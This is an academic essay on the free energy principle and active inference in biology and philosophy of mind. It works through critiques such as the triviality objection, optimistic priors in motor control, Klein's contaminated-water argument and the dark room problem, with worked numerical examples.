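In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues say that the generative model is the steady-state density, so what the system does determines what its model predicts. If an animal settles at 37°C, its model predicts 37°C, and had it settled at 39°C, the model would predict that instead. The claim that the model predicts the state the animal settles into is therefore true by definition. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) accordingly call it a tautology that the most likely behaviour of a system maximises model evidence.

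If one infers an animal's model from its habits, nothing the animal habitually does can contradict that model. But then the model also can't be wrong about what the animal needs. If the animal regulates its temperature towards 38°C when its body needs 37°C, its model and its behaviour still match perfectly. Calling this an error requires a separate standard, such as how long animals survive at each temperature.

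Alternatively, evolution and learning might shape the model. It would then be a physical structure in the organism, perhaps a pattern of connections between neurons, that helps produce behaviour. Animals whose models made a body temperature of 30°C probable would have let themselves cool and left few descendants, so most surviving animals would have models that make 37°C probable. Experiments could count against this hypothesis.

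An animal that keeps itself at 37°C and one that lies passively in a bath at 37°C might have exactly the same distribution of temperatures, so a model read off from temperature alone would be the same for both. If an experimenter cools the surroundings, the animal that regulates itself will shiver or look for warmth, while the passive one will get colder. The experimenter could also look for neurons that encode an expected temperature and alter their activity to see whether the animal starts to maintain a different temperature. A positive result would be evidence for a model inside the animal, which the steady-state density alone can't provide.

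Learning makes this hypothesis harder to defend. Da Costa and colleagues describe how an agent could learn the hidden states of its world, the strength of the causal links between them and the layout of the causal network, all by maximising model evidence. They cite AXIOM, a program based on such principles that mastered arcade games within 10,000 interaction steps. But maximising evidence favours models that fit past observations, so an animal that learned everything this way during a long famine would come to expect hunger. To keep predicting a full stomach, it would need some expectations that experience could not easily revise. Natural selection could have supplied them, but the derivation from persistence does not show that it did.

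In simulations, the modeller usually specifies the generative model. Da Costa and colleagues explain that an active inference agent's behaviour depends only on this model, and they regard choosing the right kind of model for an artificial agent as an open problem. A modeller who enters a mean of 37°C gets a simulated animal that seeks 37°C, and the mathematics would work equally well for one that seeks 10°C. Making the model predict conditions in which the agent would survive is therefore an engineering choice, which should be judged by how well the agent does what its designer intended.

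Biehl and colleagues exempt simulations of this kind from their critique, because they assume from the start that the agent minimises free energy. The simulations would still be valid if the derivation failed, but their success doesn't support the derivation. A simulated animal that keeps warm because a programmer specified 37°C in its model is no evidence that real animals acquire such a model just by persisting.

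## What counts as existing, and whether the claim is trivial

The derivation from persistence starts with things that exist, where existing means little more than repeatedly returning to a limited set of states. Ordinarily, when we say an animal exists, we might also mean that its condition stays typical, that it is alive, that it is still the same individual, or that it leaves descendants. For most animals these go together most of the time, so it is easy to establish a claim for one meaning and then rely on it for another.

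### Four readings of existence

In the reading closest to the mathematics, existing means staying within typical states. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a distribution with a sharp peak around the conditions an organism needs to survive, then add that, more precisely, these are the conditions that characterise the organism. What is typical of an organism can differ from what it needs to survive. For example, a person's first flight is untypical but almost harmless, while stiff joints are typical of old age but have no benefit.

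Staying alive is a stricter requirement. The enactive approach traces the mind to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) defends this approach using autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings. A cell qualifies because its metabolism builds the enzymes and membrane that metabolism needs.

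To understand how a system keeps its identity through change, it helps to separate its structure from its organisation, as Di Paolo and colleagues do. The structure is the system's actual components and their relations at a given time, and the organisation is the abstract set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is. A child's structure changes enormously by the time she is old, but she remains organised as a living thing. Two different moths share an organisation, so identity must also require an unbroken history.

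Reproductive fitness is a matter of how many descendants an organism leaves compared with its rivals. Five cases pull the readings apart.

| Case | Stays in typical states? | Stays alive? | Keeps its identity? | Reproduces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone at room temperature | Yes | Never alive | Yes | No |
| Candle flame | Yes, until the wax runs out | Never alive | Arguably | No |
| Caterpillar that becomes a moth | Not by a caterpillar's standards | Yes | Yes | If it breeds |
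| Salmon that dies after spawning | Typical of the species, but happens once to each fish | No | No | Yes |
| Person who dies for strangers | No | No | Only if identity lies in commitments | Not by this act |

### The hard cases

Suppose someone warms a stone to 30°C and puts it back in a room at 20°C. If it loses heat at the rate in the earlier temperature equation, it will be at about 23.7°C two hours later. Its temperature moves toward values with lower surprisal, just as the animal's did. Defining existence as staying alive correctly excludes the stone, because it produces none of its own parts. Di Paolo and colleagues make the same point with a crystal, which forms once in a solution and then lasts. They note that Friston recognised in 2013 that low entropy is not enough to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone. But Hohwy wants to describe any self-organising thing, and defining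 existence in terms of life is too narrow for that because it rules out every artificial agent in advance.

The flame is a harder case than the stone because it lasts only while matter and energy pass through it, and its own heat melts its fuel. If staying alive just meant self-maintenance, the flame would count as alive. It fails the autopoietic test because it does not make its wick. That result seems right, but it comes from a theory of life, not from the free energy principle.

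Suppose a moth spends four weeks as a caterpillar, two as a pupa and one as an adult. Over its whole life, the probability of being a caterpillar is 4/7, a surprisal of 0.56 nats, and the probability of being an adult is 1/7, a surprisal of 1.95 nats. An adult moth that lowered its surprisal under this distribution would turn back into a caterpillar. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark (2017) argues that a living agent's boundary is neither unique nor stationary. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, he suggests treating the whole life cycle as the insect's way of minimising free energy. They object that a life cycle is not a steady state, a difficulty Clark mentions in a footnote.

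Defining existence as keeping one's identity handles the moth better, but it also counts the stone as existing, and it fits awkwardly with surprisal. Surprisal comes in degrees, whereas on Di Paolo and colleagues' account a system either has an autopoietic organisation or lacks it. An animal therefore can't regulate itself by tracking gradual changes in that organisation. It must also be sensitive to whether its present course is leading towards death.

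Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, spawn and soon die. Defining existence as reproductive fitness explains this. A salmon whose model assigned a high probability to a long life at sea might live longer, but it would leave no offspring to inherit the model. However, a mule is sterile and keeps itself warm as well as a horse does, and it would be odd to deny that it exists in whatever sense matters for agency. The fitness definition also makes the lineage the thing that persists, although the individual fish has the sensations.

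Fitness can explain some human self-sacrifice too. Dying to save three siblings may preserve more copies of a person's genes than surviving would, since each sibling shares about half of them. But fitness does not explain dying for strangers. We might say that someone who does this keeps their identity in the sense of living up to their commitments. Hohwy allows that people can act to support, and even reshape, their model of themselves. If a woman who thinks she would never leave a child to drown dies saving one, she has provided good evidence for her view of herself.

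But Hohwy identifies the agent with the whole model and treats the self as only part of it, so she supported her self-model through an act that destroyed the whole model. If she had stayed on the bank, she would also have provided evidence for a self-model, though a less flattering one. If either choice counts as self-evidencing, the concept doesn't explain why she made the one she did. Hohwy considers whether self-evidencing is inherently egotistical and concludes that it leaves room for ethics and value, but that they cannot arise from it alone. That is reasonable, but it means his account allows for self-sacrifice without predicting it.

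### The triviality objection

The derivation supports only the typical-states reading, and on that reading a stone self-evidences too. We therefore learn nothing specific about people from the claim that they self-evidence. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015), Hohwy acknowledges that readers may find the theory too ambitious or too trivial to take seriously.

The problem is older than the free energy principle. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, traces it to the British cybernetician William Ross Ashby, who held that survival is only stability under disturbance. For Ashby, a pendulum coming to rest and an animal adapting to a new place differ only in how complex the process that restores stability is. He accepted this because he wanted to explain behaviour without purposes. Nave points out that many of his successors want to keep purposes. She thinks they must either treat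 talk of goals as a convenient fiction or accept what she calls "mathematically-motivated animism", the view that pendulums have goals too.

One reply to the charge of triviality is that nobody expects a principle of physics to distinguish between kinds of system. Hohwy, like Friston, compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action, and no physicist objects that least action covers both a thrown ball and a planet. The comparison is fair up to a point. But to predict anything from least action, a physicist needs a formula for the particular system, and that formula excludes most of the ways the system might move. The generative model is the counterpart of that formula, but it excludes nothing the system does if a theorist has simply read it off the system's behaviour. Nave makes a similar complaint in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), where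 she says that a flexible enough formalism can describe anything, perhaps more tractably, without telling us anything new.

Another reply is that agents persist differently from stones, because they can compare possible actions by their likely consequences. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes models in which an agent scores its plans by how well they reduce uncertainty and bring about preferred outcomes. Stones have no plans, so the difference is real, and a theory of planning can be informative about people. But stones persist without planning, so planning does not follow from persistence and the theorist has to add it as a separate assumption. Using planning to distinguish agents from stones may also put the line in the wrong place, since it groups a bacterium that only reacts to its present surroundings with stones, and a machine that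 forecasts with people.

Williams (2022), in *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?*, argues that the free energy principle does not constrain how a system persists. Suppose two animals keep their temperature near 37°C. One shivers by fixed reflex below 36.5°C, while the other anticipates the cold and finds shelter. If their temperatures have the same long-run distribution, the principle describes both equally well. We could not work out which mechanism a brain uses just from knowing that it belongs to something that persists.

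Hohwy cites Williams as a critic of the distinction between principles and process theories, but he keeps the distinction and leaves the question of mechanism to the process theories. He also thinks a self-evidencing agent must be self-supervised, meaning that it can perceive, decide and act without labelled training data or other outside guidance, and free energy is a quantity it can work out for itself. This requirement excludes theories in which the agent relies on information it could never obtain, but it does not distinguish between the two animals, because the reflex needs no outside guidance either. Williams's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers a predictive brain from persistence alone, though it does not affect direct evidence for predictive brains.

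### Living things and material turnover

Nave denies that stability is the foundation of life. She developed the argument in her 2022 thesis and then in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Her main comparison in the thesis is with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which monitors millions of sensors to hold the power lines at 400 kilovolts and uses forecasts of demand and weather to act in advance. The centre also depends to some extent on its own success, because its backup generators could not power it through an indefinite blackout.

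So the control centre stays within typical states, and it plans. But its transistors and copper wires remain intact when the power stops, so it can carry on as before once someone restores the supply. A living cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, so metabolism has to keep repairing and replacing them, and metabolism itself depends on them. If the cell goes without matter and energy for long enough, it falls apart, and restoring the supply will not revive it.

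Activities in the control centre depend on other activities, but in a cell the parts also depend on activity for their existence. Nave argues that only a system with this further dependence has its own existence as the goal of its activity. A blackout matters to the people who need electricity, but she sees no reason to think it matters to the control centre.

Nave calls this arrangement closure of constraints, following Montévil, Moreno and Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. Constraints are closed when the flows they channel also rebuild them. A water pipe fails this test because the water does not repair the pipe. Enactivists usually define autonomy as a closed network of processes that would run down without one another. Nave considers this definition too weak because it misses the dependence between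 structure and activity. The Earth's water cycle is also a loop of mutually dependent processes, but few people now think the weather has intentions.

A steady-state density cannot capture what Nave means, because it records only how often each state occurs. It could be the same whether a membrane lasted by itself or the cell kept replacing it. It also leaves out the possibility that the cell will fail, which is why the cell's work matters. Nave adds that organisms acquire new kinds of behaviour that nobody could have listed beforehand, so no fixed set of equations can specify everything an organism might do.

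Organisms and machines differ less sharply than this suggests. A bacterial spore can spend years with almost no metabolism and then germinate, much as the control centre can restart after a power cut. Nave could reply that metabolism built the spore and that the spore cannot stay dormant for ever, but then the dependence of structure on activity is a matter of degree. A defender of the free energy principle could also include membrane repair among the variables, so that the description covers material turnover, although the principle would not require any.

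Nave shows that minimising surprisal is not enough to make something alive, but her argument doesn't rule out that living things do it. In the Brain Inspired interview she accepts that organisms must keep some things stable to change others, and she has no objection to much of the work on active inference. She thinks volatile parts achieve stability by restraining one another. Her current work starts from the idea that an organism should tolerate as much variation as it can survive, which is almost the reverse of avoiding surprises. She reasons that variation prepares the organism for new situations.

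### Steady states and life histories

Di Paolo and colleagues object to the steady state because of how organisms change over a lifetime. They call a process historical when its variables, constraints and laws of change alter as well as its state. Development, habit formation and recovery from injury are historical processes. They also build such change into their account of regulation, which they call adaptivity. An organism on course to die has to alter the conditions that put it on that course, so adaptive action departs from an existing tendency. They conclude that adaptivity is incompatible with remaining in a steady state, though they don't claim to have ruled out a future version of the principle that could accommodate it.

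Part of this is too strong. When an animal develops a fever, a modeller can treat the temperature it defends as another variable, with fixed rules for how it rises and falls, and the enlarged system may still have a steady state. Modelling an ability that did not exist before in this way is much harder.

Di Paolo and colleagues anticipate several replies. One is that a whole life is a single steady state in which the organism switches between established routines. The switches would then have to occur with stable frequencies, so the organism could never learn to drive or lose interest in a hobby for good. Another is that the organism passes through an open-ended series of temporary steady states. This is closer to the facts, but it does not explain what happens during the transitions, when nothing guarantees that free energy falls. Wiese and Friston treat the steady state as an idealisation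 that holds over a suitable period. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that the free energy principle would then not be universal, and that a theory of life should explain when the idealisation fails.

They also raise a milder objection, doubting that a Markov blanket can describe every exchange between the body and its surroundings. Gravity and ionising radiation affect the inside of the body directly, and the water a person drinks does not quench thirst by carrying information. They accept that the disagreement depends partly on how one defines inside and outside.

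The path-based version of the principle responds better to the objection about history because it assumes no steady state. It fits the moth well, since going from caterpillar to pupa to adult is a probable path and the reverse is not. But the path is still defined over variables that the theorist chose beforehand, so new abilities remain a problem. The salmon's journey upriver is also a probable path, and it ends in death, like the path of the animal that stopped producing heat.

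## Acting on an optimistic prediction

An animal whose model predicts a body temperature of 37°C stays warm only if it responds to a mismatch by acting instead of revising the prediction. An optimistic prior is an expectation of a favourable outcome that the agent holds firmly enough to act to fulfil it. Junker and colleagues give a full stomach, stable blood glucose and adequate hydration as other examples. They add that the agent must be optimistic about its surroundings too, because it must keep expecting a place that meets its needs even when it is somewhere cold with no food. Proponents also use such priors to explain why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't settle in a dark, predictable room.

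On this account, the agent has a single set of predictions and no separate list of goals. Some of these predictions are favourable and firmly held, and the body moves until they come true. Limb movement is the clearest example.

### Moving an arm

When a person reaches for a cup, the conventional view is that the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles. On the active inference view, it sends a prediction of proprioceptive signals, the signals from muscles and joints about a limb's position and movement. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes how this prediction moves the arm. Receptors in the muscle send signals about its length, and how fast that length is changing, to the spinal cord, where they meet the prediction from the brain. One excites a motor neuron and the other inhibits it, so they cancel out if they match. If the arm is at the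 person's side and the prediction is for an arm near the cup, they don't match, and the motor neuron makes the muscle contract. As the arm moves, the signals from the muscle approach the prediction, and the net force falls to zero when they agree.

The same circuit produces the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's tap stretches the muscle, the muscle's signal departs from the prediction, and the leg kicks. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams and colleagues hold that movement fulfills proprioceptive predictions, whereas perception corrects other sensory predictions.

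The prediction concerns the present and, as Parr and colleagues explain, need not be a forecast. A person reaching for a cup, for example, predicts the sensations of an arm already moving toward it. Parr and colleagues compare this to a Ouija board, where a strong enough expectation that the pointer will move can lead people to push it.

A command would specify how hard each muscle should pull, which depends on where the arm starts, whereas a prediction specifies the result and leaves the spinal cord to produce the pull. *Predictions not commands* cites experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had been. This fits a signal that specifies a result, although the stimulation was unnatural and researchers dispute what it shows. It is weaker evidence that the signal is a prediction, because an older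 rival, threshold control theory, could also explain it. In that theory, descending signals set the muscle length at which the reflex starts to act, which would also bring the arm to a particular place, but this threshold isn't an expectation about anything.

### Evidence that the arm is still

Before the reach begins, the person has plenty of evidence that their arm is not moving. If the brain revised its prediction to fit that evidence, the mismatch in the spinal cord would disappear and the arm would stay where it was. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that the nervous system must therefore reduce the precision of sensory evidence during movement.

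In a set of simulations, a subject had a firm prior belief that it was producing a brief push. When sensory precision dropped sharply during the push, the subject pushed as predicted. With less of this attenuation, the push was smaller, and it was about half its full size when prior and sensory precision were equal. With too little attenuation, the subject confidently inferred that nothing was changing and barely moved.

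People seem to feel the effects of their own movements less. They find it almost impossible to tickle themselves, and when they try to reproduce a force by pressing on their own skin, they tend to press too hard. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the resulting sensations, then discounts them. Brown and colleagues point out that people are also less sensitive to an experimenter's touch while they are moving, and even up to 0.4 seconds before they move. A copy of the command couldn't predict that touch. This finding favours the view that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence in general, but it doesn't establish that people need this reduction to move.

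Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that people can perceive their movements while making them. If something unexpectedly disturbs a person's reach, they can correct it mid-movement, which would be difficult if they had suspended perception of their arm. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, relates a similar worry from Wolfgang Schwartz. If what we perceive is the content of our best prediction, we would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it, which Klein calls absurd. How serious these objections are depends on how wrong the agent's estimate has to be before the agent acts.

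### The arithmetic of a cold animal

Suppose an animal's prior expects 37°C and its sensor reads 34°C. Let o be the reading, m the animal's estimate of its temperature, Ps the precision of the sensor and Pp the precision of the prior. Leaving out terms that don't depend on o or m, free energy is:

F = ½[Ps(o - m)² + Pp(m - 37)²]

The first term grows as the estimate departs from the reading, and the second grows as it departs from 37°C. Perception adjusts m to make F as small as possible for the current reading. The result is a precision-weighted average:

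m = (Ps × o + Pp × 37) / (Ps + Pp)

Action lowers F by changing the reading. The slope of F with respect to o is Ps(o - m), so the drive to warm up is Ps(m - o), the mismatch multiplied by the sensor's precision. Brown and colleagues' rule for action has the same form. The table assumes the sensor is right and the animal really is at 34°C.

| Sensory precision, Ps | Prior precision, Pp | Estimate (°C) | Error in estimate (°C) | Drive to warm up |
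|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 34.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

In the first three rows, the animal's drive to warm up depends on overestimating its temperature. If its prior is very precise, it works hard to warm up while estimating that it is nearly warm already. It estimates its temperature correctly when the prior has no precision, but then it does nothing to warm up.

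The last row has the same drive as the first, but the estimate is only 0.3 degrees too high, because the precise sensor gives a small mismatch a large weight. The drive is [Ps × Pp / (Ps + Pp)] × (37 - o), so swapping the two precisions doesn't change it. At a given temperature, the error in the estimate depends only on their ratio. With a sensory precision of 90 and a prior precision of 10, the estimate is still 34.3°C but the drive is 27. So an animal can act forcefully on an optimistic prior and be nearly right about its condition. It can't be exactly right, because an estimate of 34°C would leave no mismatch to act on. Whether the remaining error amounts to misrepresentation is a further question. The error also shrinks as the animal warms up. At 36°C the animal in the first row estimates 36.9°C, and at 37°C its estimate is correct.

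The formula doesn't fit easily with the claim that movement requires attenuation. If the prior precision is 1, lowering the sensory precision from 9 to 1 reduces the drive from 2.7 to 1.5, whereas the simulated subject pushed harder when its sensory precision fell. The difficulty is that Ps determines both how far the evidence changes the estimate and how strong the response is. If the response instead has a fixed strength, so that the drive is m - o, the animal in the last row has a drive of only 0.3. An animal with equal precisions has a drive of 1.5, which is half the maximum of 3, much as in the simulation.

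Brown and colleagues' subject made a brief push with limited force, so a formula for a single moment is not enough to explain why the subject behaved that way. But the comparison shows what attenuation has to do. Parr and colleagues treat precision as the gain of the reflex, and link excessive precision to the exaggerated reflexes seen after some strokes. If that is right, the nervous system needs to reduce the weight of the evidence that would revise the brain's prediction without weakening the reflex as much.

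### A world that parks the car

The cold animal had its prior from the start. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, showed how an agent could learn a favourable expectation and then act on it. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test for programs that learn from rewards. A car in a valley has to park on a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

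Friston and colleagues first added forces to the simulated valley to carry the car along this route to the parking place. The agent then experienced 16 trials with no control over the car. In each trial, random pushes moved the car about and the added forces brought it back, so the agent learned to expect forces that would park the car.

They then removed the added forces, switched off learning and let the agent act. It still expected the valley to carry it backwards and then up the hill. The valley no longer did, so the agent's actions made up the difference between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed. The car backed up, climbed the hill and used a little force to stay there. A simulated wind had little effect because the agent hadn't predicted it and acted to cancel it out.

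The agent's behaviour depended on the precision of what it had learned. When Friston and colleagues reduced this precision, the car first rocked back and forth cautiously, building up more momentum than it needed. When they reduced it further, the car wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually gravity kept it there. They compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggest that the brain chemical dopamine might encode precision.

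The agent received no rewards. Friston and colleagues anticipate the objection that they did the hard work themselves by designing the training world. They reply that the agent only had to learn to perceive, not to find the best course of action. This description is fair, but the agent's favourable expectation still came from its designers, who could have given it a useless one. In another of the paper's simulations, an agent expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic looping path. It did so, but would have come to rest if it had not acted.

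Switching off learning also protected the agent's expectation that it would reach the hill. If the agent had kept learning, it might have reduced the mismatch by learning how the ordinary valley worked, and then stopped expecting to reach the hill. Friston and colleagues thought it would be interesting to see the agent adapt, but they didn't run that version. An animal's optimistic priors don't have this protection, because no experimenter switches off its learning.

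### Stubborn predictions

Yon, de Lange and Press (2018), in *The predictive brain as a stubborn scientist*, call predictions that resist revision by evidence "stubborn predictions". Someone reaching for a cup needs their prediction about their hand to resist the evidence only until the hand gets there, while an animal needs its prediction of a 37°C body temperature for as long as it lives.

Yon and colleagues suggest that evolution built some stubborn predictions into the nervous system, perhaps by providing few connections that could carry corrections upwards. Other predictions may become stubborn through learning, since people give new evidence less weight when they think the world is stable. Stubborn predictions don't always lead to action. For example, the expectation that light comes from above may be hard to change, but it affects how people see things rather than what they do.

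"Prediction" has a broad meaning here. In predictive coding, any signal that travels down the cortical hierarchy can count as one, and Yon and colleagues allow that even fixed wiring can embody a prediction the animal doesn't know about. It is fairly easy to see how wiring could resist evidence, but an animal with a fixed prediction will be in trouble if what it predicts becomes bad for it.

### Contaminated water

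Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, uses this to argue against explaining motivation with predictions alone. In Junker and colleagues' account of his argument, a person predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and the prediction drives them to drink. Then they learn that the water is contaminated. They ought to stop drinking it, which requires them to revise the prediction. But the prediction could make them drink only because it resisted revision.

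Ordinary Bayesian updating wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the person has been thirsty ten times and drunk water on nine of them, so they give the prediction a probability of 90%. After thirty more occasions without water, the probability would fall to 9 in 40, or 22.5%. In a drought, they would lose the drive to find water when they needed it most. If the prediction rested on 10,000 occasions instead of ten, another thirty would make almost no difference, and they would keep the drive.

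Updating also goes wrong when the water is contaminated. Each time the person drinks it, the prediction that they drink when thirsty comes true and gains support. If they feel ill afterwards, that is evidence about the water, but it doesn't count against the prediction.

One could add an exception, so that the person predicts drinking unless the water is contaminated. But there are many other reasons not to drink, and Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that our beliefs contain exceptions for every situation. Just twenty independent yes-or-no conditions would give more than a million combinations. A well-organised model could instead have one exception for water that would do harm, but it would then need a way to determine which water is harmful and how much harm is too much, which begins to look like a measure of value.

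Klein thinks the problem is easier to solve if beliefs and desires are separate, because the person can then keep their beliefs about thirst and come to prefer bottled water to tap water. Klein's argument concerns how an optimistic prior could change, not whether such a prior is itself a kind of desire.

### Precision that depends on context

Defenders of the single set of predictions reply that its precisions can change with the circumstances. In Andy Clark's version of this reply, as Junker and colleagues describe it, desires are predictions over various timescales, and their motivational force depends on their relative precision. A prediction could then lose influence without changing its content. If the cold animal in the first row of the table had a prior precision of 0.1 instead of 9, its prior would still be centred on 37°C, but the animal's drive would fall from 2.7 to about 0.27.

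The mathematics allows for this. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, sensory precision depended on the subject's own estimate of how hard it was pushing, so a belief about one thing changed the weight given to evidence about another. A belief that the tap water is contaminated could similarly reduce the precision of the prediction that the person drinks it. In a related proposal from 2009, Friston and colleagues suggested that a shock to the foot is a surprising stimulus that lowers precision, which prevents the animal from learning to predict the punished behaviour. That proposal wouldn't cover someone who has drunk from the tap for years and stops because they read a warning.

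Yon and colleagues (2020) object that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could update it. They conclude that a prediction can't work as a desire and as a belief sensitive to evidence at the same time. The last row of the table suggests that this conclusion is too strong. In that row, the animal's estimate changes by 0.9 degrees when the sensor reading changes by one degree, yet the animal still has a substantial drive. The centre of the prior stays at 37°C whatever the sensor reads. Klein's problem is about changing the prior, so a good sensor doesn't solve it, but a precision that varies with context might.

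The model would still need a reason to lower the right precision. Precision normally measures how reliable a prediction or signal is, and contaminated water may quench thirst as reliably as clean water. People avoid it because it causes illness. Adding another optimistic prior, such as the expectation of a normal temperature, would not be enough. A fever would violate that prior, but the agents described so far act on mismatches they already have, and a person at the tap is thirsty and has no fever. For tomorrow's fever to affect what they do now, they have to compare the consequences of drinking and not drinking before acting.

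## The dark room objection

An agent that acts to make its predictions come true could also make prediction easier by going somewhere nothing happens. Suppose an agent's only aim is to keep its sensory input predictable. If it finds a dark, silent room that never changes, it will soon predict its input perfectly and have no reason to leave, since anywhere else would bring prediction errors. People and most animals don't live like this, so, according to the dark room objection, keeping their input predictable can't be their only aim.

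*What do predictive coders want?* notes that the mathematician David Mumford described something similar to the dark room in 1992, when he compared the cortex's pursuit of perfect prediction to Nirvana, though he didn't intend this as a criticism. Junker and colleagues regard the dark room thought experiment as the main source of the intuition that people need desires as well as predictions.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

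Predictable input can mean input that the agent predicts with few errors from moment to moment, or input that has low surprisal given the conditions in which that kind of creature usually lives.

Suppose an animal's hunger starts at 2 and rises by one unit for every hour in the dark room, and the animal has learned this pattern. It predicts its hunger exactly, so its momentary prediction error is zero. But if hunger in its species is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, then after eight hours its surprisal is 8 nats above the minimum. An animal that minimised only momentary error would stay and starve, while one that minimised surprisal relative to its species would leave to eat.

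Proponents of the free energy principle usually answer this objection by appealing to surprisal relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room problem a misunderstanding, because it confuses the entropy of the input alone with long-term surprise given a model. Suppose an animal's model assigns a 5% probability to an hour of dark and silence, 30% to an hour with food, 30% to an hour with company and 35% to an hour of rest in daylight. If its life follows those proportions, its average surprisal is 1.24 nats. In the dark room its input has no entropy, but every hour has a surprisal of 3 nats.

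However, with the same numbers, an animal that rested in daylight for every hour of its life would have a surprisal of only 1.05 nats, lower than for the varied life. Under this model, the animal would leave the dark room but could then rest in the sun until it starved. To avoid this, the model has to keep track of time, so that a meal becomes more probable after several hours of rest.

### Cave-dwellers and camera robots

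*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, posed a dilemma. How surprising an input is depends on how the agent interprets it. If theorists can attribute any interpretation they like to the agent, the claim that agents reduce surprise is true by definition. If agents have no interpretation and go by the raw frequencies of their sensations, they should head for the nearest dark room.

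Thornton illustrated the first half of the dilemma with four imaginary camera robots at a football match, each of which sees a patch of pink. One thinks pink is an unlikely colour for an object in a stadium, and crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. Another finds blobs of colour normal and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands football, realises there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. All four are reducing surprise, so we can't predict what a robot will do from the principle alone.

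Friston replied that a dark room has low surprisal only for an agent that evolution or development has fitted to it. Cave-dwelling animals are fitted to it, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests that a bat might be too. A creature that expects food, company and stimulation will find the room surprising and leave. He accepted that it is a tautology to say that dark-room agents exist only if they can, and compared this to the tautology that surviving organisms are fit.

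This answers the objection about the creature's usual conditions but not the one about momentary error, since an agent that learned quickly enough would come to expect the dark. Friston has to assume that some of the agent's expectations resist learning, as optimistic priors do.

Clark asked where the agent's model comes from. Friston answered that for any environment a single model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection favours it. When Clark objected that many species share a woodland, Friston said that one could in principle rank them by their average surprise. But a tapeworm, whose surroundings hardly vary, would presumably outrank a songbird, although both species are doing well. Ranking creatures this way makes the dark room attractive again, this time as a standard for evolution.

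Clark concluded that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, and that the difficulty now is to explain how we became such creatures. But the original objection still recurs. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a more recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and gives essentially Friston's answer, that surprise is always relative to a model.

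### Explaining too much

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone granted that an agent would leave the room if it predicted that it wouldn't stay there, but they worried that this kind of answer could explain anything. We could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't keep still, or give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute over behaviourism in the 1950s. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, so when people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, they must be reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this explanation was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations that appeal to self-prediction.

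The charge is fair when the only evidence for a prediction is the behaviour it is meant to explain. An experimenter could look in an animal's neurons for separate evidence that it predicts a certain body temperature, but a comparable test is much harder to think of for a person's prediction that they give to charity.

Sun and Firestone also deny that hunger would drive a prediction-error minimiser out of the room, quoting Klein's forecast that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". This is a good objection to minimising momentary error, but not to minimising surprisal relative to the creature's usual conditions, since prolonged starvation is far outside them.

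### Whose optimism?

Later that year, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that the predictions are not arbitrary. Some are deeply rooted in the body, such as the expectation of adequate blood glucose, which persists through a famine. Others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that the theory is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

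In their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone argue that calling a prediction optimistic presupposes a desire, because to be optimistic is to predict that what you want will happen. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist would predict a feast with friends. They don't think evolution can define optimism either, because the ascetic has put aside many of the drives that evolution gave her.

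A defender could avoid the word "optimistic" and say only that some predictions are firm enough to produce action. Such a prediction doesn't presuppose a desire, but it also isn't guaranteed to be good for the agent, and we still need to know why the ascetic's firm predictions are about meditation. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people learn their goals by Bayesian inference, partly by observing their own choices. That could explain how a goal becomes established, but not what produced the first choices.

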